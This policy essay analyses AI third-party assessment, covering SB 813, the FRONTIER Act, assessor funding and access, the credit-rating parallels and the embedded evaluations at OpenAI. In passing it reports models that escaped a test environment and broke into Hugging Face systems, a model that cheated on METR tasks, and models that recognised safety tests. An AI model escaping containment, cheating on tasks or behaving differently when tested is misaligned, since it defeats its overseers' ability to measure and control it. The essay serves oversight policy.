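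California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026. An earlier version would have protected certified developers from being sued for harm, but the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is much weaker. The state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) by January 2028, but no developer has to hire one. If somebody sues a developer over harm from its model, the fact that it had an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary and flexible.

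SB 813 explicitly lets an IVO take money from the developer it assesses. The fee must be a reasonable market rate and may not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for approval, but the market rate will be hard to establish while contracts are few and private. The rule also does not stop a developer from rewarding a friendly IVO by hiring it again. IVOs must report each year any funding changes that affect their independence, so the law should at least fill some of the gaps in the ICML map.

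A companion law, AB 1405, requires California to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls that developers need to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). CalMatters notes that the law also bars auditors whose ties would impair their independence. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade body, opposed them because it feared California would create a separate system while national and international standards were still developing. If many states set up their own registries, the cost of registering in each would probably favour large firms like Accenture over small specialists.

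Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act. Restrepo (2026) says in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that it could become the first comprehensive American framework for overseeing frontier AI. As introduced in July 2026, the bill would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs to audit their risk management and report to federal officials. A revised version, which the news site Transformer covered in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Without a binding standard, auditors would have to decide for themselves how much safety was enough, and developers could choose among them on that basis.

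| Scheme | Status in early December 2026 | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What an audit or approval is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Developer | Developer, presumably | Keeps a public promise |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Developer, presumably | Developer, presumably | Meets a legal duty |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code linked to a binding law | Developer | Developer, normally | Helps to show compliance with the AI Act |
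| Connecticut pilot | Law | Developer, from up to five approved IVOs | Developer, typically | Helps in court |
| California SB 813 | Law, effective January 2027 | Developer, from designated IVOs | Developer, at market rates | Counts as evidence in court |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer, typically | Meets a legal duty |

### The case for competing private assessors

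Most of these schemes draw on the idea that licensed private assessors can oversee AI better than a government agency acting alone. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman divide the problem into two gaps. Governments lack technical knowledge, which is mostly held by the companies, and the companies have no democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

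Their answer is a form of regulatory market, an idea that Gillian Hadfield developed and that Bova and colleagues modelled. The government might set a target such as a low enough risk that AI helps someone make a biological weapon, and IVOs would compete for licences by showing that they have credible ways to test for that risk. An IVO could lose its licence if it misled the government, lost its independence or failed to keep up with the technology. Poorer countries could also rely on IVOs that a trusted foreign government had licensed, instead of building an expensive agency of their own.

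Hadfield and Freedman point to FINRA, a private body that regulates thousands of American brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. FINRA is a good example of private expertise working under public authority, but a weaker example of competition between regulators, because brokers cannot normally switch to a more lenient one.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a more voluntary system, in which developers would opt in to oversight by a government-authorised private body. The body would check that they met a higher standard of care than the law normally requires. In return, people could not sue a certified developer for harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. Several bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

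Ball's strongest argument is that a private body overseeing a whole company could change its methods without waiting for a new law. Some regulations applied only to models above a certain size or training cost, and they missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the initial run. Developers now update models almost weekly. A private body could also pass safety information between developers, who might break competition law if they shared it directly.

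If every developer must have an IVO, as in the original FRONTIER Act, a strict IVO can lose clients only to other licensed IVOs. In Ball's scheme, a strict assessor's clients can also leave and return to the ordinary legal system. Ball sees this as useful competition with existing law. It would discourage pointless rules, but it also limits how much a private body can demand before its clients decide that legal protection is not worth the trouble.

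Several apparently separate endorsements of these schemes come from the same small, closely connected group, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVO laws, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his paper. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of the Californian bill.

### Shopping for a lenient assessor

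An article in AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that certify them, which would give IVOs a financial reason to relax their standards. The article favours requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. Brundage and colleagues also worry that developers will shop for favourable auditors, and propose standard terms of engagement to prevent it.

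A developer can shop for a favorable audit even if every assessor is honest. Suppose each of five approved assessors has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. A developer that hires one at random has a 20% chance of getting a flawed model approved. If it can try all five and use the most favorable result, and their mistakes are independent, the chance rises to 67%. Real assessors share methods and would often make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. Bolton and colleagues' model of ratings includes a remedy, which is to make developers publish every result. This would reveal the assessments that found the flaw.

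A developer can also shop for an assessor before anyone runs a test. It can read assessors' past reports, talk to them about methods and hire the one whose views it finds most reasonable. A lenient assessor may sincerely believe that its rivals exaggerate the risks, but it will still win more work and grow faster than they do. The market as a whole can therefore become more lenient even if every assessor reports what it believes.

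Assessors may learn to anticipate this. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said evaluators had told her they must be careful because "we want them to let us back in", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). Her remark is second-hand and does not identify the evaluators, but it describes the pressure the theory predicts.

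A valuable certificate makes developers more willing to be assessed, but it does not necessarily make them safer. Suppose a developer expects to lose $400 million a year in lawsuits, and a certificate would block all of them. A strict assessor charges $10 million and requires $150 million of safety work. The developer would accept, because $160 million is less than $400 million. But if another licensed assessor charges the same fee and requires only $20 million of safety work, the developer can get the same protection for $30 million. It will choose the lenient assessor unless the extra safety work would bring it more than $130 million in other benefits. In practice, the least demanding licensed assessor sets the standard.

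Supporters of regulatory markets reply that the government can take away that assessor's licence. As in the model by Bova and colleagues, this works well only if the government learns what the assessor missed. California's agency must set up procedures for suspending IVOs that fall short of appropriate standards, but it can suspend only those whose failures it detects.

Courts and customers could also learn to distinguish between certificates. California's weak legal benefit has an advantage here over a complete shield. An audit is only evidence, so a judge can give more weight to a thorough one and less to one from an assessor known for approving everything. Developers then have some reason to hire the more credible assessor, but a small and uncertain benefit may not persuade many of them to hire anyone.

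### What happened when credit-rating agencies changed who paid

Credit ratings provide some of the best evidence on both parts of this argument, because the agencies changed who paid them and later faced new competitors. Until the early 1970s, investors paid the main American agencies for their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds, but S&P did not do so until 1974.

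Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the gap between these dates to compare the two agencies' ratings of about 800 corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Because both agencies were rating the same bonds, a change in the economy cannot easily explain this.

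S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because the issuer was likely to pay higher fees or because its credit was weaker. This is what one would expect if fees caused the change. But the study doesn't establish which set of ratings was more accurate. S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid, so the higher ratings weren't necessarily inflated.

More competition among rating agencies paid by issuers seems not to have improved ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. They compared Moody's and S&P's ratings in industries where Fitch was strong with those in industries where it was weak. As Fitch's share grew, the older agencies' ratings rose. Their ratings also became less closely correlated with the interest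 rates investors demanded, and worse at predicting defaults. Together these results suggest that ratings lost quality and did not just become more generous.

One explanation is Strausz's theory that competition reduces the future profits that keep a certifier honest. But Fitch did not enter industries at random, and Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that the effect disappeared once they allowed for lasting differences between industries. The evidence that competition harms ratings is therefore disputed, but neither study offers much evidence that it improves them.

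Competition from a rating agency paid by investors had a better effect. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, compared S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones, which charged investors, began covering them at different times. Afterwards, S&P's ratings responded more to the companies' credit risk, and its rating changes gave investors more information. Xia attributes this to S&P's concern for its reputation, since investors could now compare its ratings with those of Egan-Jones. Egan-Jones may have chosen companies that were attracting more attention from everyone, including S&P, which would explain part of the improvement.

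The studies suggest that who pays a new assessor matters more than how many assessors compete. If developers pay, they have one more assessor to choose from when they want a favorable audit. If somebody else pays, readers can use the new assessor's findings to check the other audits.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like credit-rating agencies, AI assessors are paid by the company they examine for an opinion on matters that outsiders cannot easily judge, and that company may be able to take its business elsewhere. Jiang, Stanford and Xie found that S&P became more generous where it expected high fees. This is especially worrying for AI because almost every frontier developer would be a large client for a specialised assessor.

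AI assessments are also harder to check than credit ratings. If a bond's price falls while its rating stays high, investors have an obvious warning that the rating may be wrong. Enough companies default over a decade for researchers to check which agency was right. There is no market price for the risk that a particular model will help someone attack a power grid, and such disasters are too rare to be used to measure assessors' accuracy. Smaller failures, such as models escaping from tests or users defeating safeguards, are more common and could provide a rough substitute if developers reported them consistently.

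AI audits may be less vulnerable than credit ratings in other ways. A bond issuer almost always wants a higher rating, but if Leicht is right, a developer may welcome a finding that its model is dangerously capable. An assessor paid to measure capabilities could therefore face pressure to exaggerate them. This difference from credit ratings doesn't help much with audits of safeguards, since few developers would want to advertise that their controls had failed. The direction in which a fee might influence a finding thus depends on which kind of finding the developer would like.

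The rules that give credit ratings their value are also older and more entrenched. Many investors could buy only bonds with a high enough rating, so issuers needed one even when nobody trusted it much. Hardly any law yet depends on an AI certificate in this way. Legislators in Ohio and Congress can still decide, before a large industry grows up around selling approval, whether it should bring an automatic benefit.

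Xia's result is the hardest to transfer to AI. An agency paid by investors can form a useful opinion from published accounts and bond prices, without the issuer's help. An AI assessor paid by insurers or large customers could test public models, but would know little about a developer's security or the models the developer uses only internally. Donors already pay some assessors to examine the same developers that commercial firms assess for a fee. If both published their findings, and the developer had shown them the same evidence, a softened commercial report would be easier to notice.

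## How funding affects access to developers

An assessor that refuses a developer's money still needs access to the developer's models, documents and staff. It can look for another donor or client if one withdraws, but only OpenAI can let it study an unreleased OpenAI model. An assessor that hopes to be invited back may therefore soften its report even if the developer pays it nothing.

### Access as a form of payment

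Bak-Coleman gives the example of Andy, an invented evaluator who fears that the developer won't invite him back after an unflattering report. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, can't address this fear. Although a standard can set conditions for the current evaluation, it can't oblige a developer to offer another one.

Access can also help an assessor raise money from other people. Suppose a non-profit raises $8 million a year from donors, mainly because it can examine models that no other outsider sees. If losing access would cost it three years of that income, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing access by 30 percentage points, the report costs it $7.2 million on average. This loss is larger than the $4 million deterrent in the earlier invented example, where the fee-paid assessor stood to lose only $3 million.

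Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, ask whether evaluators can choose what to test, publish without restriction, continue when new models appear, and test aggressively without risking their access. They treat a donor's grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but a developer's free credits as only partly under its control, because the developer can withdraw them. In the African projects they studied, evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on others for computing and models were at most partly independent. This result follows partly from their definition of independence, which requires secure resources.

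Developers don't always withdraw access from assessors who criticize them. METR judged Anthropic's February 2026 risk report inadequate, and Anthropic still gave METR wide access in October. Shutting out a well-known critic would attract attention, so less famous assessors have less protection. Outsiders also can't see the criticisms that assessors decided not to make.

### What an assessor needs to see

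The Frontier Model Forum says that developers bring in assessors at the times, and with the depth of access, most likely to produce useful results. Deeper access can reveal warning signs that a model's answers don't show. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly anyway, so it did not seem to be hiding its abilities. But Apollo Research could also read records of its reasoning, and in 52% of the samples it found at least moderate signs, not visible in the answers, that the model knew this was a safety test.

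Computing resources also affect the result. When the UK AI Security Institute let models use 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) instead of 10 million in a hacking test, their performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A developer that supplies too little computing can therefore make its model look safer without changing the report. OpenAI advises describing such a score as a lower bound.

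Assessors also need time to read what a model did, because a hurried test can make it look more capable than it is. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After staff reviewed the model's work and excluded the tasks on which it had cheated, the estimate fell to about six hours.

Secrecy is sometimes a real obstacle to access, because assessors want to protect their test questions and developers want to protect their models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Both sides approved the code, and the encrypted questions and model then entered a secure computing environment, so neither side had to reveal its secrets to the other. This method gives developers less reason to refuse a test, but assessors still need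 their consent, and it does not help assessors interview staff.

### OpenAI's contracts and the gpt-oss review

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. OpenAI offers all of them payment or free use of its models, and some decline. Payment never depends on the results, but testers sign nondisclosure agreements and must get written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews drafts to protect confidential information and check facts.

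The contracts define confidential information broadly, including the testers' own work, the terms of the contract, and anything they produce with a model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed date of publication. Under these terms, if a tester found a flaw so serious that OpenAI never released the model, the tester could not publish the finding without OpenAI's permission. In one of the excerpts, the restrictions end after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the warning might be of little use.

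METR worked under such terms when it reviewed gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI was about to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone would be able to retrain it. OpenAI retrained the model for biology and hacking tasks to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. METR then reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement.

OpenAI sent METR a draft paper, a description of the training data and records of tests on an earlier model. It limited METR to recommendations that improved the tests, concerned catastrophic risk and were achievable within 14 business days. The review did not cover whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

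METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. The difference may be the recommendation to publish clear criteria for calling a model's abilities "High", the level that triggers stronger precautions. METR classed this recommendation as only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but did not share them.

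OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review. It asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published version, because it considers drafts confidential. METR disclosed the removal, said its conclusions had not changed and kept its criticism of the missing thresholds. The review's narrow scope probably limited the public's knowledge more than the editing did, since readers learned a good deal about how OpenAI tested the model but not whether METR would have released it.

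### Embedded assessments at OpenAI and Anthropic

Apollo Research and others have long argued that testing a model shortly before release is too late. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems run by Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

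In September, frontier developers promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to training, testing and use of their models, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The research organisation GovAI supported the idea the same month. Its *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessments run continuously, and that assessors publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to escalate concerns.

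Anthropic's embedded assessor is Accenture, a paid contractor with a long-term commitment. OpenAI chose short pilots with four specialised organisations, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review in which Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and may screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle trade secrets, but it also lets a developer keep out an assessor it considers too harsh.

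Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings, so it can learn of problems without relying on managers to report them. Customers and regulators will see only the public version.

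Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models secretly work against their developer and whether the developer's safeguards would detect this. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may not ask Apollo to redact evidence just because it is unfavorable. But Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

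METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire will study the models' inner workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer. Mowshowitz thinks this work looks more like contracting than assessment. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, already has a stake in Goodfire.

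The biggest change since 2025 is that assessors can now describe the limits on their work. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls permissions to disclose such limits "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential. Apollo Research has already used these rights. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo Research, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and Apollo Research might therefore be unable to reach a conclusion. Under the confidentiality terms OpenAI published in 2025, a tester would have needed permission to disclose this.

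OpenAI still controls most of the access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce partly agrees with the critics, saying its own access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilots give outsiders more access than they had before, but less than the developers promised in September.

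### The open letter and the nuclear comparison

Two months before OpenAI's announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the minimum conditions for embedding evaluators. Besides barring other significant business with the developer, the Forum says developers should not own or govern their embedded assessors, and assessors should accept no reward that depends on their findings. It asks for full editorial control and openness about methods, findings and access. It also asks each developer to host several organisations with different expertise, and to let them report where they disagree with one another or with the developer's staff.

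OpenAI's pilots meet the condition on using several assessors and partly meet the one on openness. Transluce's agreement is harder to reconcile with full editorial control, because it bars Transluce from publishing any results on internal-only models. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to its *Governance* page, yet it accepted weaker terms than the letter asks for, presumably because it would otherwise have seen much less. If the forum's chair cannot get all of the forum's conditions from OpenAI, a less prominent assessor is unlikely to.

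Bak-Coleman notes that embedded assessment borrows from the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. In the United States, these inspectors work for a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and have offices at the plants. The commission's regulations require a plant to give them the same immediate access as its regular employees. The plant does not choose the inspectors, edit their reports or decide whether they may return.

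Nuclear operators pay fees that cover most of their regulator's budget, so industry funding need not let companies control who enters their sites. The AI pledges use similar language about employees, but the assessors have no legal right to stay. Nuclear inspectors can also check what they see against detailed licence conditions, while AI assessors often have to work out for themselves what good practice is.

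### The dismissals at OpenAI

An assessor inside a company depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

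The three researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to NPR, Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The three also said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators.

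Both accounts could be partly right, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an assessor something it needs to know. Judging the dismissals would require knowing what Korbak shared with METR and what OpenAI had authorised him to share.

Whoever is right, an employee who saw a colleague lose his job over contact with an assessor will probably say less to the next assessor. The three researchers said in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Apollo Research's terms also make private conversations difficult, because its staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with an employee who approaches them without prior approval. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list. That helps an assessor who knows whom to ask for, but not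 a worried employee who wants to remain anonymous.

### Who can enter, and whom they choose

The table compares what different sources of money mean for access.

| Source of money | Who decides on access to non-public material | Means of forcing a refusal open | Developers it tends to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | The developer, unless a law says otherwise | Legal powers, where they exist | Those that matter to public safety or to ministers |
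| Developer's fee | The developer | Only what the contract grants | Those willing to pay |
| Donations | The developer | None beyond public criticism | Those that interest donors and staff |
| Profit share | The developer, or whoever designs the scheme | Any rights attached to the stake | The most profitable |
| Certification fees | The developer, by applying | Refusing the certificate | As many as will join |

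Public funding alone does not give assessors access to developers. The British and American institutes rely on voluntary agreements, though governments can put pressure on developers in other ways. In summer 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). A developer that fears such treatment has good reason to let government testers in. But the threat is a crude substitute for a right to read documents and interview staff, and Fortune described the government's decisions as having few rules and little transparency.

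The European Union's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. This power matters most after an accident, when the developer has the most to hide. In late July, a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the US government to investigate the Hugging Face incident with independent auditors, according to MeriTalk. METR had no power to demand access for its investigation, so OpenAI could have stopped cooperating.

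Assessors that need a developer's consent can examine only the developers that give it. Apollo Research lists assessments of models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which are among the companies most open to outside testing. Its reports include caveats as well as favourable findings. For example, it found that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than earlier models, but warned that the model's frequent remarks about being in a test reduced Apollo's confidence in that result. Selection is a greater problem than promotional reporting, because a developer with worse practices can decline to be assessed.

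An assessor funded by donations has more freedom to choose what it studies. It can test any public model as a customer, and if a developer has published a model's weights, it can study the model closely without asking. In those cases, it is limited more by money than by permission. Any other access requires the developer's consent, which the assessor's donors can make harder to get. Curi reported that some evaluators had been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work. A developer or government could have honest doubts about such ties, or use them as an excuse to exclude a demanding assessor.

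An assessor with a profit share has a reason to concentrate on the most profitable developers. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and an audit would reduce the chance of an accident at either one by two percentage points. The first makes a profit of $20 billion a year, which an accident would wipe out. Auditing the first developer is worth $400,000 to an assessor with a 0.1% share. The second developer makes a loss, so auditing it adds nothing to this year's payments, even though the public would benefit just as much. A long-dated share would give the assessor a stake in the second developer's future profits, but it would still provide no financial reason to audit a company that nobody expects to make money, such as one that gives its models away.

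This matters less if the assessor receives a share of the whole industry's profits and a separate body decides which developers it examines. The assessor may even have a financial reason to visit an unprofitable developer, because an accident there could frighten customers away from other companies.

### Admission to a certification scheme

A body that certifies developers, such as an IVO, may earn more with each developer it admits. Suppose a scheme charges each member $5 million a year, spends $3 million a year overseeing each one, and has shared costs of $6 million a year. It needs three members to break even. If it has two members and the next applicant has weak security, refusing that applicant leaves the scheme losing $2 million a year. There are so few frontier developers that another may not apply.

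Admitting a weak developer could also make the certificate less valuable to existing members. If each then paid $300,000 less, the scheme would need at least seven existing members for the lost fees to exceed the $2 million the newcomer brings in. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so a scheme for frontier developers may never be large enough to have this financial reason to reject weak applicants. A broader scheme that also certified smaller companies could be stricter with any one of them, provided that buyers noticed when it lowered its standards.

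Charging every applicant for the assessment, whether or not it passes, would weaken the scheme's incentive to admit applicants but not remove it, because only admitted developers pay the yearly fee. The scheme could instead get its running costs from another source, or leave admissions to people who are not responsible for its budget. With either measure, the scheme could still set a standard low enough for every likely applicant to pass.

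A scheme may also have a legitimate reason to admit a weak developer. If membership is voluntary, a rejected developer can carry on with nobody watching, while a member has to show the scheme its systems. Provisional membership could be a compromise, in which the developer opens its systems immediately but gets no certificate or legal benefit until it meets the standard. The scheme would need to set a firm deadline, or a developer might advertise its provisional status for years while the scheme collected the fees.

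## How funding affects resignation, dismissal and withdrawn approval

An assessment, or the approval that came from it, can end in four ways: the assessor resigns, the developer dismisses the assessor, the assessor withdraws its approval, or the developer leaves a voluntary scheme. The table shows how each one affects the assessor's income.

| Event | Appropriation | Fees | Profit share |
|---|---|---|---|
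| Assessor resigns | Rare, and the budget normally continues | It loses a client | It may keep its stake, which loses value if it explains why it left |
| Developer dismisses assessor | The developer can stop cooperating but does not control the budget | It loses a client | It loses future payments if the contract ends them |
| Assessor withdraws approval | No direct loss, though ministers may object | It loses the certification fee and perhaps the client | Its stake loses value |
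| Developer leaves scheme | No direct loss, but less to assess | The scheme loses a member's fees | Payments continue only if the contract outlasts membership |

An assessor paid by fees loses the client when it resigns, whether or not it explains why. Once it has decided to resign, it has little more to lose by speaking out, unless its contract forbids this or other developers would then avoid it. An assessor that keeps its profit share after resigning loses nothing by leaving, but every damaging detail it reveals reduces its future payments, so it does best financially by leaving quietly.

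Cancelling the stake on resignation would remove that reason for silence, but it would also make resigning much more expensive. A contract could instead replace the stake with a fixed sum, agreed at the start, when the assessor leaves. The assessor would then gain by resigning whenever the stake was worth less than the sum, but bad news would no longer cost it anything.

A public body rarely resigns, because the government set it up to do this work. Its officials can leave, as CAISSI's director did in July 2026, but the institution remains. The closest equivalent to dismissal is for ministers to narrow the body's mandate or for the legislature to stop funding it.

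Withdrawing approval is awkward under any funding arrangement, because it makes people ask whether the assessor should have approved the model at all. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes its systems. They propose that approvals lapse automatically after a material change. An assessor would then only have to decline to renew an approval, which is easier to defend to a client than withdrawing one.

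A developer may face only minor consequences for leaving a voluntary scheme. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the president planned to name someone to oversee the White House accord. But the government announced no way to enforce it, so a company that left would mainly risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure.

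### An assessor that cannot see the documents

Suppose a developer claims that none of its models has escaped from a test environment since the spring. An assessor asks for the security logs, and the developer refuses because they contain trade secrets. The assessor can approve the claim without mentioning the refusal, issue a qualified report explaining that it could not confirm the claim without the logs, or resign and say why.

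The next table gives invented costs for each choice. As in the earlier example, an assessor that hides something has a 20% chance of exposure, which would cost it $20 million, so silence costs $4 million on average. The other assumptions are:

- **Fees:** A qualified report lowers the chance of future work worth $10 million by 30 percentage points. Resigning loses all of that work and $2 million of unpaid fees.
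- **Profit share:** The assessor has a long-dated 0.1% share and keeps it after leaving. A qualified report costs the developer $1 billion in profit, and a public resignation costs it $5 billion.
- **Appropriation:** The assessor has a budget of $60 million and a 10% chance of losing it after a qualified report. The chance is 20% if it stops testing the developer, since legislators may wonder what they are paying for.

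| Source of money | Stay silent | Issue a qualified report | Leave publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | $4 million | $3 million | $12 million |
| Profit share | $4 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| Appropriation under political pressure | $4 million | $6 million | $12 million |

The fee-paid assessor does best by issuing the qualified report, but only by a small margin. If the chance of exposure were 10%, silence would cost it $2 million and become the cheapest choice. The holder of the profit share has more reason to issue a qualified report, especially since the logs might reveal a flaw that could later ruin the developer. However, it can also resign without giving a reason and keep its stake, an option not shown in the table. Readers would then learn nothing about the logs.

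The public assessor does best by staying silent because the example assumes strong political pressure. With a secure budget, it would have no financial reason to hide the refusal. A public body with legal powers could also demand the logs, and the developer would have to hand them over or break the law.

Resigning publicly is the most expensive choice in all three rows. A well-known resignation might reduce the cost by attracting donors or more cautious clients, but an assessor can't count on that. An assessor who resigns also loses any chance of seeing the logs later, and the developer may carry on with nobody watching. Threatening to resign can be more useful than resigning, particularly when the developer needs a report by a fixed date and has no time to find a replacement.

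### Qualified opinions and disclaimers

Financial auditors have standard ways to report that evidence is missing. If the gap is important but affects only part of the accounts, the auditor issues a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for that part. If the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor issues a disclaimer, meaning it gives no opinion. An adverse opinion means the auditor has enough evidence and concludes that the accounts are seriously wrong.

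In the example, the missing logs would justify a qualified opinion if the audit also covered many other safeguards that the assessor could check, or a disclaimer if it covered only containment.

A disclaimer also lets an assessor avoid the choice Buck Shlegeris describes between marking a developer down for secrecy and giving a best guess. He mentions AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers. It first gave Google a poor security score because the company had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. A disclaimer would have made no claim about how good Google's security was, but it would also have been less useful to a reader who had to choose between developers.

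Disclaimers work in finance because American regulators generally don't accept accounts that carry one, so the company has to produce the evidence or miss its filing deadline. Where AI assessment is voluntary, a developer can publish or withhold a disclaimer and release the model either way. Apollo Research's warning that it might be unable to reach a conclusion about OpenAI informed the public but did not oblige OpenAI to provide more access.

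Illinois comes closer to the financial model. A version of SB 315 passed by one chamber of the Illinois General Assembly entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for its work and requires the auditor to describe in its report what information it reviewed. A developer that fails to have the required audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The text doesn't settle whether an audit that ends in a disclaimer would count. Even if it didn't count, a $1 million penalty would be small compared with the $2 billion a developer could lose by delaying a release.

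A licence can give an assessor a stronger reason to report gaps and flaws. Under the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an assessor must describe in its report any material limit on its access. The government must also revoke an assessor's licence if models it verified turn out not to control catastrophic risk acceptably, unless the assessor had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

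This rule gives a fee-paid IVO a reason to report a flaw even if it may lose a client by doing so, because hiding the flaw could lose it the licence and therefore every client. Ohio's bill would also let the state's attorney general revoke licences, according to the Ohio Legislature. The threat is weaker if an IVO thinks the government is unlikely to discover the flaw or would hesitate to close one of the few qualified assessors.

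### Disclosure when an auditor leaves

When an American listed company's auditor resigns, refuses to stand for re-election or is dismissed, the company must announce this within four business days, as Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* explains. The company must also ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account of the reasons. If the auditor declines to write one, the company should disclose that too, under SEC guidance (2008).

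The company must also report disagreements with the former auditor, including disputes over the scope of the audit. A serious argument about access to a warehouse could qualify. The SEC requires the disclosure to cover the last two financial years and the period since. If a company's financial year ended in December 2025 and its auditor left in October 2026, the disclosure would have to go back to January 2024.

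A company must disclose some problems even if it and its auditor don't disagree about them. The law firm Perkins Coie gives the example of unresolved new information that materially affects the reliability of an earlier audit report. The company must separately announce the hiring of its next auditor.

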